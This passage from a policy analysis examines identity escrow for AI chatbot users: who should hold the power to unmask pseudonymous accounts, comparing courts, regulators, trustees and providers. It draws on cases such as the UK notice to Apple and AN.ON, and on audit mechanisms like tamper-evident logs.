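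The design guards well against mass surveillance, since police need the physical phone, and against secret access, since they cannot hide what they have done. Ozzie pointed out that manufacturers already guard the valuable keys they use to sign software updates. Critics answered that a company signs updates fairly rarely, whereas police might ask it to unlock thousands of phones a year. A cryptographer also found that an attacker could trick investigators into getting the passcode for a phone other than the one they hold. Ozzie's proposal therefore reduces the problem of guarding a key and checking requests, but doesn't remove it.

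Defenders also dispute the claim that offenders will leave. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) describes a 2018 essay in which technical officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ argued that criminals would not simply change services once they learned that the authorities had access to one. This is plausible for messaging, because a drug dealer who moves to an obscure app has to persuade his customers to move too.

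### Lawful access in Britain and the EU

The British government is still pursuing access to encrypted data, though mostly in secret. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets it give a company a technical capability notice, which requires the company to remain able to provide data to the authorities. It gave Apple one over Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for iCloud accounts only on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the accounts even if it receives a lawful request. Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025.

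That August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had issued a new order in September. Apple's first legal challenge ended because circumstances had changed, and the company started a second in July 2026.

On 19 November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal publicly confirmed that Apple had received a notice, although the government had argued that even admitting this would damage national security. According to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), the tribunal inferred that the government had already authorised briefings to the press, and held that anyone with a passing interest in the subject knew about the notice. The tribunal did not decide whether the notice was lawful (Carmichael, Chamberlain and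 Johnson, 2026). The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

According to Martin, the government argues that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home or car and that the online world should be no different. It says the notice only requires Apple to keep helping the police as it has for years. That is a fair description for accounts without Advanced Data Protection, whose keys Apple holds. For an account with the feature, Apple could comply only by rebuilding access it had deliberately given up.

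The EU has been more cautious. In July 2026 its member states adopted temporary rules that let messaging services voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material until 2028. The rules exempt end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

The European Commission also asked an expert group to identify ways for police to access encrypted data without weakening cybersecurity or fundamental rights, with conclusions due in 2026. Austria's national cybersecurity team, CERT.at (2025), passed on a colleague's joke that these aims contradict each other. The original plan, from June 2025, gave no sign of a law requiring companies to break encryption, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access*. But the Commission does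 want to give Europol, the EU's police agency, new decryption tools from 2030 (Wahl, 2025).

### Which premises apply to names

Abelson and colleagues objected in 1997 to creating a path to private data where none had existed. AI providers already have a path to the user's name for most consumer accounts, and giving the names to an outside opener would make an attacker's job harder. But adding an opener to a service that knows nobody's name, such as a relay that sells anonymous credit, would create the kind of new path they objected to.

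A rough calculation shows that an opener can lower or raise the risk of exposure, depending on the system it replaces. Suppose that each year a provider has a 2% chance of losing its stored conversations to thieves, and an opener has a 2% chance of losing its key. Over ten years, a provider that stores names with conversations has about an 18% chance of exposing both the names and the conversations. If thieves must steal the conversations and the opener's key separately, the chance falls to about 3%. If nobody can recover the names, the chance is zero, unless the conversations themselves identify the users. The real figure for an opener would probably be above 3%, since a foreign intelligence service that had stolen the conversations would have good reason to go after the key too.

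Whether the commercial objection to Clipper applies to identity escrow also depends on what the escrow replaces. Clipper offered customers less privacy than the encryption they could already buy. Identity escrow would offer more privacy than an ordinary named account, so a provider might be able to sell it as an improvement. It would look much worse to customers who had been promised complete anonymity.

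The experts' premises carry over unevenly.

| Premise about key escrow | Does it carry over to identity escrow? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stored keys attract attackers | Fully | One key, or one set of key shares, can unmask many users |
| Large systems are too complex to secure | Partly | One company runs the service, but many agencies can send it requests |
| Access spreads across jurisdictions | Fully | Many governments can demand a name |
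| Escrow undoes the protection of deleted keys | Partly | The provider already reads the text, but old sealed names can still be opened |
| A key holder can forge messages | Not at all, if users keep their own signing keys | The opener can recover a name but cannot sign for the user |
| Determined offenders go elsewhere | Partly | They can use open-weight models, though usually less capable ones |

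#### The value of a stolen name

A thief who already has a year of someone's pseudonymous conversations needs only a name to connect a real person to questions about an illness, a divorce or a crime. Without the conversations, the name shows little except that the person uses a popular chatbot. Once the name is stolen, the person cannot change it the way a company can replace a stolen key.

The opener's records would be valuable too. Abelson and colleagues point out that Chinese agents once broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out which of their own people the Americans were watching. A spy who saw the opener's list of requests could similarly learn that investigators had connected him to his account, even if he learned nothing about anyone else.

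An AI provider's opener might be easier to protect than the escrow agents of the 1990s because it would probably receive fewer requests. OpenAI made about two police referrals a day in the third quarter of 2026, and received between three and four government requests a day for non-content data in the first half of the year. Except in real emergencies, an opener could handle that many requests with a key kept offline. If it also had to open an identity for every child safety report, it would open about 700 a day, or one every two minutes, and would have to keep the key online.

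#### One company and many callers

Identity escrow at a single provider avoids much of the complexity that worried the experts. The provider controls the log-in system and can update it for everyone at once, without coordinating 800 products from competing companies or persuading the industry to adopt a standard. But the cryptography is more complicated than ordinary encryption, and researchers have repeatedly found gaps in the security definitions for group signatures.

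Checking who is making a request would be about as hard as it was in 1997. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given users' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who sent forged emergency requests in the name of the police. The hackers needed only a convincing email and an employee afraid of delaying a genuine emergency. The same trick could work on an opener, because it does not require breaking any encryption.

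#### Compelled access

A provider that cannot identify its users can truthfully tell a government so. Once an opener can unmask them, the provider can resist a demand only by refusing, and a court may not allow that. Any country where the provider or the opener has staff could then apply pressure. In the United States, names are also easier to demand than conversations, since a subpoena is often enough to obtain them.

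The Apple case shows how a government might go further. Britain ordered Apple to keep an ability it wanted to give up, and for almost two years would not admit having done so. The November judgment does not establish whether the same power could apply to an AI provider's log-in system. But a government that can require access to encrypted files might well question anonymous access to an AI model, particularly if another provider has already shown that an opener is practical.

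An opener based in a trustworthy country could still be unacceptable to people elsewhere. A user in Brazil may not want an American body to be able to name her, and the Brazilian police may not want to ask one for permission. If each country insisted on its own opener, every sealed identity would have several keys, and its safety would depend on the least careful keyholder.

#### Old records and forged messages

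Forward secrecy protects a conversation from outsiders, but an AI provider is part of the conversation and has to read the text to answer. Identity escrow therefore doesn't remove any secrecy between the user and the provider's software, though it does create a similar problem for names. If an opener used the same key from 2026 to 2036, someone who stole it in 2036 could unmask users from ten years earlier, as long as the sealed identities still existed.

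Changing the opener's key every month and destroying the old keys would limit the damage. The experts could not recommend this in the 1990s because governments wanted to decrypt communications long after they took place. An AI provider that deletes its logs after 30 days has little use for older names, but police who discovered a crime six months later would lose their chance to identify the user.

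Having users sign their own prompts largely removes the danger of forgery. The 1997 report argued that there was no legitimate reason to escrow signature keys, because anyone who recovered one could impersonate its owner. In a well-designed group signature scheme, the opener, who can identify the signer, never receives the user's signing key.

#### Open-weight models

Offenders can avoid monitoring by running an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to download, on their own computer. They need no account, so there is no account holder to unmask, and no provider sees or logs their prompts. The largest models need expensive hardware, and renting it may leave a payment record with a cloud company, but that company does not necessarily see what the customer types.

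Chatbot users can leave a service more easily than the criminals GCHQ had in mind, because they do not have to persuade anyone else to move. Some stay because the best open-weight models have usually trailed the leading closed ones by months, and an attacker may need the stronger model. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude despite the risk of detection. Even with identity escrow, however, such a group could hide behind stolen credentials.

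The advantage of closed models is also temporary. Once an open-weight model can write a particular kind of malware, a careful attacker can use it to avoid monitoring at OpenAI or Anthropic, and the open-weight model's developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Identity escrow would then do little against established methods of attack, though it could still help against those that need the newest models.

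Planned violence is different because a person does not need a powerful model to describe a grudge or a weapon. Someone like the woman in Florida who used Claude as a diary has probably not compared providers' monitoring policies and is unlikely to switch to an open-weight model because an opener could recover her name.

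## Who should hold the power to unmask

Even if an opener guards its key well, someone has to decide when to use it. Unmasking involves four powers: requesting a name, approving the request, carrying it out, and benefiting from the result. Suppose the supplier whose customer list Marta's AI agent copied wants to sue the person responsible. The supplier requests the name, a judge approves the request, and the opener recovers the name. The supplier benefits because it can now sue, while the judge gains nothing by approving the request. If the supplier also ran the AI service and held the key, it could take every step alone, and Marta might never find out.

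### Pseudonyms inside one employer

Some office workers already use AI under an arrangement of that kind. Microsoft Purview's Insider Risk Management tool helps organisations catch staff who leak data or steal intellectual property. By default, the analysts and investigators who use it see a label such as ANON2340 instead of an employee's name. Microsoft says in its privacy guide that hiding names helps prevent bias and conflicts of interest. Organisations can turn the labels off, according to Microsoft's *Manage username privacy in insider risk management*.

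In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that analysts would be able to read employees' AI prompts and the responses, even while the employees were pseudonymous, if the software had associated the messages with a risk. heise online's *Microsoft Purview* reports that employees stay pseudonymous until an authorised analyst reveals their identity. Microsoft planned to turn the feature on by default. It counted administrators and analysts among the people affected, but not the employees whose prompts the analysts would read.

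Purview restricts access by role and keeps audit logs, so a curious colleague cannot simply look someone up. But the employer appoints the analysts, decides who may lift a pseudonym, and can discipline anyone who is identified. The pseudonyms therefore protect employees from snooping and snap judgements, but not from the employer. In a small office they may not provide even that protection, because an analyst who reads a prompt about a difficult manager could easily guess who wrote it.

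### Pseudonyms issued by a state

China's national network identity service hides people's names from companies but not from the state. *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), issued by the Ministry of Public Security and five other departments, took effect on 15 July 2025. Anyone with a valid identity document can apply for a "network number", a string of letters and digits with no readable personal details, and a certificate that carries it. When an app has to verify a user's real identity, the user can present these instead of an identity card. The app normally learns only whether the check succeeded, and may not demand the readable details unless a law or regulation requires them or the user agrees.

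This improves privacy because fewer companies hold copies of people's identity documents. The scheme is voluntary, and apps must give the same service to people who verify themselves another way. About 6 million people had activated an identity by May 2025, according to Xinhua's *6 million cyberspace IDs granted in China* (2025).

But the state platform that issues each number can link it to a person's legal identity. Article 9 bars the platform from using the data for anything except registering and verifying identities, unless the person separately consents or other laws and administrative regulations allow it. The rules do not require court approval to identify anyone, and the police and internet authorities that run the service also punish breaches of the rules.

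A state that controls the credential can also withdraw it. A critic quoted in *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (Network of Chinese Human Rights Defenders, 2025) warned that the authorities could "effectively erase your entire online existence". Under the older system, someone banned from one platform could still use others. The danger depends on how voluntary the scheme remains, since the state cannot withdraw a network number from someone who never had one.

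### AN.ON and the German courts

AN.ON was a German service that let people browse the web anonymously by passing their traffic through a chain of servers. The Technical University of Dresden ran its main servers, and one of its partners was the ULD, the data protection authority of the state of Schleswig-Holstein. *Report on the Criminal Justice Process against "AN.ON"* (Bäumler, Federrath and Golembiewski, 2003) gives the operators' account of what happened when the police wanted to identify a user.

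In June 2003 police in the state of Hesse asked for a user's IP address in a child pornography case. The operators replied that they kept no such records. An officer then asked whether they could record future visits to a particular web address, and staff said they could if a judge ordered it. The team wrote a logging function, apparently before any order arrived.

German law allowed the police to monitor future communications only for crimes on a fixed list. The rules for obtaining connection records were easier to satisfy. The ULD told the federal police that they needed a monitoring order, but a lower court in Frankfurt issued one for connection records. The order was also badly drafted. Read literally, it covered an address that AN.ON's users shared, and the website that interested the police appeared only in a covering letter.

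The ULD appealed but had to comply in the meantime, so the operators began logging visits to that one site. On 11 July a higher court suspended the order. Because of what the court called a "technical mistake", its decision did not reach the ULD until 26 August. By then the software had logged one visit, which took place after the suspension.

The operators switched off the logging and refused to hand over the record. The following Saturday, police arrived at the Dresden institute director's home with a search-and-seizure order from the lower court. They apparently threatened to confiscate the service's hardware, according to EDRi's *German anonymiser raided by police*. The operators gave them the record under protest. On 15 September the higher court ruled for the operators. It held that the rules on connection records applied only to data a service already collected. A complaint against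 the seizure was still undecided when Bäumler and colleagues wrote their report later that month.

In this case, different parties held the four powers, and the operators used every legal means they had. They won, but the police had obtained the record 16 days earlier. If an appeal does not delay disclosure, it mainly protects future users, not the one whose record is disclosed.

The operators also didn't tell users about the logging function until people found it in the published source code. They believed the law barred them from discussing a live investigation, but later called their silence a mistake. The Register (2003) argued that they could have posted a warning that the authorities might be monitoring the service, leaked the story to the press outside Germany, or shut down the affected servers in protest. A university project could perhaps have shut down its servers, but an AI company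 with a billion users almost certainly would not.

### Vehicle certificates in the United States

The operators could comply with the order because they controlled all the servers in AN.ON's main chain. A system designed for American cars spreads this kind of control across several bodies. In this design, cars broadcast their position and speed as often as ten times a second so that nearby cars can warn their drivers of a collision. Each message needs a signature to keep out fakes, but a permanent signature would let anyone with a few roadside receivers track a car.

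Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, therefore give each car at least 20 certificates a week, and the car switches between them, for example every five minutes. A registration authority knows which car asked for certificates but cannot read them. A certificate authority writes them but does not know which car receives them. Two linkage authorities each supply a secret number, *v*₁ and *v*₂, and every certificate carries the combination

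*v* = *v*₁ ⊕ *v*₂

Neither linkage authority can recognise a car's certificates using only the number that authority holds. If other cars report that a car is sending false messages, a fifth body, the misbehaviour authority, investigates, but it has to ask the other bodies for help.

| What the misbehaviour authority wants | Who else must cooperate |
|---|---|
| To learn whether one car sent two suspicious messages | The certificate authority and one linkage authority |
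| To stop a car from getting new certificates | The certificate authority and the registration authority |
| To let every other car recognise its remaining certificates | All four |

The answers reveal as little as possible. A linkage authority can answer the question about two messages with yes or no. The registration authority adds the car to its own blocklist without telling the misbehaviour authority which car it is. To expose the car's remaining certificates, the linkage authorities release the current week's secret seed. Each seed is a hash of the one before, so anyone with the released seed can calculate later seeds but not earlier ones. The car's past journeys therefore stay unlinkable.

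The yes-or-no question would let an AI provider link suspicious prompts without learning a name. But if the provider asked it about every pair among 1,000 prompts, which would take 499,500 questions, it could group all the prompts by user, just as it could with permanent pseudonyms. Brecht and colleagues strongly recommend that the other bodies limit the number of requests they answer.

An early form of the design had run in a pilot, and by 2018 the design was a leading candidate for a national system. It is a better model for linking and banning than for police referrals, because its procedures exclude a car rather than name its driver.

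### Whether splitting a key splits the power

Brecht and colleagues require separate organisations, not just separate computers, wherever two bodies could track a car by combining their information. This is stricter than many descriptions of threshold opening, which specify how many key holders must cooperate but not who they are. Clipper, for example, had two key holders, both agencies of the same government.

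Five trustees in one country could all receive the same court order. The earlier estimate of a 0.1% chance that an attacker controls three of them assumed that the trustees were independent. If there is also a 3% chance that their government secretly orders all of them to cooperate, the total risk rises to about 3.1%, and adding four more trustees in the same country would hardly reduce it.

A shared employer or funder can have a similar effect without any order. If the AI provider pays the trustees and renews their contracts each year, a trustee who often refuses its requests may soon lose the job. Even well-paid trustees with secure jobs have a reason to approve. If a trustee refuses a request and an attack follows, an inquiry will probably find the refusal, whereas wrongly approving one may harm only a user who never learns of it.

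If all five trustees read the same one-page summary from the provider's investigator, a misleading summary is likely to mislead all of them, and requiring more approvals would not help much. Giving one trustee the full conversation, or the job of arguing the user's side, might help more.

Technical variety protects against other failures. In the vehicle design, a group of "electors" can vote to replace a compromised root authority, the body at the top of the certificate system. The design needs 2*n* + 1 electors to survive the loss of any *n*, so five can survive the loss of two. Each elector can use a different cryptographic method, so that breaking one does not break them all. Trustees could similarly use different software, but a government order would still reach everyone in its jurisdiction.

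Spreading trustees across countries and time zones makes them harder to coerce but also harder to reach at night. If each has an 80% chance of responding within an hour, the chance of getting enough responses in that time depends heavily on how many are required.

| Trustees needed | Chance that enough respond within an hour |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94% |
| 7 of 9 | 74% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% |

These chances apply only if everyone who responds agrees. A one-in-four chance of delay might be unacceptable when a shooting is imminent, but it would hardly matter for a month-old data theft.

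### Compelled access to AI records

AI providers currently hold most users' names, so investigators send their demands to the providers. OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, 309 in the second half of 2025 and 794 in the first half of 2026, counting requests for names, content and emergency disclosures. This elevenfold rise far outpaced growth in the number of ChatGPT users.

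Who approves these requests depends partly on where the user lives. OpenAI's American company will disclose a name in response to a subpoena, which may not need a judge's approval. Its Irish company serves users in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Except in emergencies, it will disclose a name only if a judge has authorised an order under Irish law. Police from other countries must normally go through diplomatic channels to get such an order.

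The FBI does not need a judge's approval either when it uses a national security letter to seek information about a user's identity. Companies may report these and other national security demands only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, so the public cannot tell whether it received any.

Providers do turn some requests down. In the same six months, Anthropic provided data in response to 7 of 20 requests for account information and both requests for content. It also encourages agencies to approach a business customer directly where they can. In practice, this gives the customer the power to unmask the user, whether or not it has lawyers who would resist the request.

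#### Warrants and lawsuits

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data, in the child abuse investigation in Maine, was fairly narrow. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, notes that it sought whoever had entered one specific prompt and received two long, specific responses, so it was very unlikely to match more than one person. A warrant for everyone who had searched for a street address could cover an arsonist, a taxi driver and all the guests at a party there. OpenAI complied by sending a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public, and investigators arrested a suspect. OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the account "unambiguously", and Pfefferkorn asks how the company would apply that to a prompt many people had typed.

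Private litigants can also get chat records. A *Washington Post* review, summarised in TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. In one, lawyers for Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube obtained the ChatGPT history of a teenager who had sued the companies over social media addiction. In many criminal cases, the police can find the conversations by searching a phone, without going to the AI company, and sealing names at the provider does not prevent this.

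#### The New York Times's case against OpenAI

The order that affected most users came from a copyright lawsuit that the *New York Times* filed against OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), this included chats that users had deleted themselves. The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero data retention. Enterprise and education accounts were exempt, and OpenAI had no stored text to keep for customers with zero data retention.

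Judge Sidney Stein upheld OpenAI's duty to preserve chats in June. The parties then agreed to end it for new conversations from 26 September, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In October it said that only a small legal and security team could access those records.

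By November 2025 the dispute had moved from keeping conversations to handing them over. Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that she rejected OpenAI's offer to search for the relevant conversations instead, and that Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* confirms that the company complied. In March Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

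Wang considered users' privacy adequately protected by removing identifying details from the logs and by a protective order limiting what the parties may do with them. The experiments on recognising people from their writing suggest that the protective order matters more, since some users can be identified from the text alone.

The plaintiffs wanted evidence about copyright rather than users' names. If OpenAI had given its users' names to an independent opener, that opener would have had no say in these orders, because a court can order a company to hand over conversations without asking for names. The people who receive the conversations might still work out who wrote them.

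### The function-creep argument

Function creep is the gradual extension of a power beyond the purpose that justified it. Critics of openers, the parties who can unmask users, fear that a system built to find terrorists will end up being used to find shoplifters or protesters. Their argument has several premises, some better supported than others.

The argument begins with the claim that investigators will learn what the opener can do and ask for more of it, which good evidence supports. Pfefferkorn puts it as "if you keep it, they will come", and recalls that Google received so many demands for location history that it stopped storing Android users' data. OpenAI's figures fit the same pattern. But a growing number of requests is not in itself function creep, because every request might concern a serious crime.

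The argument then depends on the purposes widening. This seems plausible because each new use can resemble one people have already accepted. If an opener can name a bomber, it is hard to explain why it should not name an arsonist, and then someone who sells stolen cars. Known demands for AI records already involve cases ranging from child abuse to copyright. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would resist a warrant based on prompts about protests, abortion or immigration status. But nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary stored records, and an opener's rules could be tighter from the start.

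The expansion happens only if the people who approve requests also fail to stop it, and the evidence on this is mixed. The lower court in Frankfurt approved an order without a proper legal basis, then approved the seizure of the record that the order had produced. The higher court refused to interpret the law so broadly. Google contests at least some warrants for the identities of people who searched for particular words.

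The last premise is that powers rarely shrink once they have been extended. The preservation order is a partial counterexample because it stopped applying to new chats after about four months, but OpenAI had to keep most of the old ones. Google did reverse the growth in location requests, but only by no longer holding the data that police were requesting. An opener would have to destroy its key to do the same.

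Defenders reply that a narrow legal mandate can stay narrow. Under the stricter German rules, the police had to suspect one of the listed crimes and show that other methods would be hopeless or much harder. An order lasted three months unless a court extended it. After their dispute, AN.ON's operators accepted that they would obey such orders, while redesigning the service so that nobody could monitor all its users at once.

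A mandate of this sort seems to need a statute that lists the permitted purposes, a court willing to enforce the list, and an operator with the money and willingness to appeal. China's Article 9 also limits how officials may use identity data, but an administrative regulation can create an exception. Company policies are weaker still, since OpenAI can rewrite its own at any time. Even a strong statute can change, and AN.ON's operators were more worried about the legislature than about their remaining court case, according to EDRi's *Legal victory for German anonymiser AN.ON* (2003).

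### Comparing the candidates

No candidate does well on everything that matters.

| Opener | Independence | Speed | Expertise | Exposure to legal compulsion | Ability to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Low, since its reputation is at stake | Minutes to days | Strong on misuse | High | Can challenge orders, and can refuse informal requests |
| Business customer | Low towards its own staff | Often fast | Knows its staff, but may not understand the misuse | High, often with fewer lawyers | Weak if its own managers want the name |
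| Court | High in some countries, low in others | Hours to weeks | Strong on law | Low, though higher courts can overrule it | Strong |
| Regulator | Independent of the company, but not always of the government | Hours to days | Could be strong on both | High | Depends on its statute |
| Independent trustee | Depends on who pays it | Hours, if somebody is on call | Has to hire it | High | Depends on its funds for litigation |
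| Several jointly | High if their countries and funding differ | Depends on how many must respond | Mixed | Lower if they are in different countries | In a three-of-five system, any three can block a request |

The provider is best placed to request an unmasking because it understands the evidence best and can act first. It is poorly placed to approve the request because concern for its reputation could bias the decision. The dispute over Tumbler Ridge is partly about whether concern for OpenAI's image influenced a decision not to call the police. After a scandal, the same concern could lead a company to refer far too many people to the police. A business customer has similar conflicts of interest and can also fire the person it identifies.

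A judge is much better placed to approve requests, at least where courts are independent, but courts have little experience of running secure key systems. A trustee could hold the key instead and open an identity only on a judge's order. OpenAI received only about one emergency request a week in the first half of 2026. A judge on call could probably handle those and the company's own police referrals quickly enough, though not its child safety reports.

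A regulator can defend users' anonymity even though it is part of the state. The ULD, a public authority, fought the federal police on behalf of anonymous users. It had legal expertise, a duty to protect privacy and no commercial relationship with the police or the users. A regulator would be less likely to do this if a minister could dismiss its head.

Sharing the decision among several bodies works best when they have different loyalties and evidence. A judge, a privacy regulator and a civil society group would probably have more useful disagreements than three security companies. They would also be slower, and some suitable groups may refuse to take part because holding a share of the key would make them partly responsible for everyone unmasked with it.

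## Checking how the power to unmask is used

Splitting the power to unmask users among several bodies makes abuse harder, but someone still has to be able to detect it. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures to eavesdrop on a love interest. The law required a judge's approval, but the scheme ran for about a year.

Accountability for unmasking has four parts: every unmasking is recorded, outsiders can check the record, the person affected can contest the decision, and misuse has consequences. A company can provide some of these without the others. It might keep a complete and accurate record that only its own staff can read, or allow appeals but never tell users that they were unmasked.

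### Logs that an opener can avoid

The simplest record is a log in which the opener writes down each opening, but it is weak if the opener can recover a name without making an entry. For example, an opener's staff might use a program that logs every request, while an engineer can copy the key and decrypt names on her own laptop. The log would not include her decryptions, which are the ones most important to catch. Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, point out that misuse of a stolen decryption key is especially hard to notice because it need not leave any trace. By contrast, someone who steals a signing key has to show a forged signature to somebody, and an investigator may find it.

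One remedy is for the recipient to reject anything that is missing from the log. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, describes software that checks for proof that an entry is in the log before accepting it, and some web browsers do this with the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Browser makers have good reason to enforce this rule, but police who receive the name of a suspected bomber have little reason to reject it over a missing log entry. Kaptchuk therefore argues in *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors* that the cryptography should make the key unusable until the audit trail exists.

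### How a tamper-evident log works

An opener could also write an entry and delete it later. A tamper-evident log exposes deletions and changes. Suppose that a log has four entries. The operator hashes each one to get *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄, then hashes the results in pairs:

*a* = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂)

*b* = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄)

root = *H*(*a*, *b*)

The operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies *h*₄ and *a*. Anyone who has the third entry can then compute *h*₃, *b* and the root, and check that this root matches the published one. Changing a single letter of any entry would change the root.

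According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), the length of these proofs grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so each proof for a log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes. A second kind of proof shows that today's log still begins with everything in an earlier version. An auditor who saved last month's root can use this second proof to confirm that nobody has since removed any of the entries the log held then.

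If the operator showed an auditor and a user different logs, the two could discover this by comparing roots, but they could not discover an opening that the operator never logged. The proofs don't establish that an entry is true, so an employee who looked up an ex-boyfriend could record the lookup as a safety review. Somebody also has to read the log and react, which is why transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* recommends a "tight feedback loop".

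### Anthropic's record of staff access

Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a log of this kind, still in beta, for eligible business customers. When an employee views a covered prompt or response, the customer receives an entry with the time, the employee's department and the reason, either a safety review or an incident investigation. The customer can check on its own computers that nobody has rewritten the log. Google began offering cloud customers records of staff access in 2018, according to eWeek's *Google's Cloud Access Transparency Logs Now Generally Available* (2018).

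The log partly supports Anthropic's promise, made with its 30-day retention rule, that reviewers cannot suppress or modify the record of their access. But Anthropic's internal tools create the entries, and a customer cannot confirm that staff have no other way to access the text. Anthropic can also change the terms, although one past change improved them by adding the tamper-evident log, which an earlier version of *Access Transparency* did not include.

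The coverage is narrow. It excludes consumer plans, Claude's enterprise chat product, access through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, and companies that serve Claude to their own end users. Entries can take two business days to arrive, and they go to the customer's organisation, which may not tell the employee who wrote the prompt. Most importantly for pseudonymous users, the entries cover views of messages but not lookups of a person's name, so an Anthropic employee could apparently identify an account holder without creating an entry.

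### Public proofs about secret orders

In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) designed AUDIT, a system for the American courts that lets the public check secret surveillance orders. It addresses a complaint by Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge. Courts often seal these orders and forbid companies to tell the target. Many temporary seals become permanent because the courts forget about them. Targets cannot appeal against orders they don't know about, and companies save money by cooperating, so higher courts rarely review the orders.

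AUDIT relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The author of a document *m* picks a long random number ω and publishes

*c* = *H*(*m*, ω)

This reveals nothing useful about the document. If the author later releases *m* and ω, anyone can recompute *c* and confirm that the document is the original. The system adds these to a public ledger that nobody can edit:

1. A judge who approves an order posts a commitment to it, along with the date when the seal expires.
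2. The investigators post a commitment to their request to the company and a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the order, for example by naming the same email address.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and the ledger, hands over the data, and posts a proof that it disclosed only what the order covered.
4. Once the seal has expired, anyone can ask the judge to release the order and compare it with the commitment.

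A prosecutor who forged an order would get stuck at the second step, because no judge would have posted a matching commitment.

Judges can also publish national totals without revealing their own figures. Each judge splits a number, such as how many orders she issued to Google, into 12 secret shares and sends one to each of 12 appeals courts, which calculate the total together. Her figure stays secret unless all 12 courts are compromised. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, slightly more than the federal judiciary, the appeals courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds. Counting how many judges had exceeded a given number of orders took tens of minutes in large tests.

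Each proof is 287 bytes, excluding the commitments it refers to, and takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create. Checking one took at most about a third of a second, even when it hid which of 1,000 orders had authorised the request. Approving surveillance often takes hours or days, so these delays would hardly matter.

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot make the ledger match what happened. They assume that judges post honestly. A company could report investigators who ask for more than they have posted, and investigators could report a company, but if the two colluded, they could post nothing. As a fallback, a trial judge could demand the ledger record when prosecutors present the evidence. This would give police a reason to insist on proper records, but it would not help someone they investigated and never charged.

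Collusion is a bigger worry when an AI provider volunteers a user's name to the police. Both want the referral to happen, so neither has much reason to report the other for leaving it off the ledger.

### Making the record a condition of access

Green and colleagues try to close this gap for encrypted messages. In their design, police cannot decrypt anything until they activate a warrant by publishing a proof and a summary on a public ledger. The proof shows that the warrant satisfies a public policy, which might limit the number of targets. The summary might give the type of crime but not the suspect's name. The ledger holds no secret key, so breaking into it would not help a thief decrypt messages.

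Their term "abuse-resistant" means that people can detect abuse quickly and replace the keys, not that abuse is impossible. Whether people can do even this depends on when the message was sent.

The design is feasible with known cryptography if police activate the warrant before the message is sent. The sender's device fetches the latest warrant information in disguised form and attaches a second encrypted copy of the message. Police can read that copy only if the warrant covers the message.

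If the message came before the warrant, the sender has to lock it so that only someone who later proves they have published a valid warrant can open it. This requires extractable witness encryption, in which the "key" is a proof that some statement is true. Cryptographers doubt that a general version can exist. Green and colleagues prove that any system able to unlock earlier messages in this accountable way would provide a form of witness encryption, so a cleverer design could not avoid this requirement. They suggest that access to past messages may be inherently open to abuse. They were testing what is feasible and did not propose deploying such a system.

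AI providers mostly face the harder case, in which the user's identity is sealed before any suspicion arises, because the prompt itself is usually what raises it. Someone holding an ordinary unmasking key could use it without logging the request. If the key were split among five trustees, with any three able to unmask a user, each trustee could refuse to use their share until the request was logged. Three dishonest trustees could still unmask a user secretly.

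### Judging whether an opening was justified

None of these mechanisms can show that unmasking a user was justified. A ledger can prove that a judge approved a request and that the company disclosed only the name the request covered, but somebody has to read the case to judge whether the woman in Florida who said she used Claude as a diary was dangerous.

An independent inspector could check whether openings were justified without publishing anything about the user. If 20 of 200 openings were unjustified, an inspector who read 20 cases chosen at random would have about an 89% chance of seeing at least one of them. The sample has to come from a complete log, or the company could leave out embarrassing cases. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, a commissioner audits the use of surveillance powers and must tell someone about a serious error that affected them if that is in the public interest.

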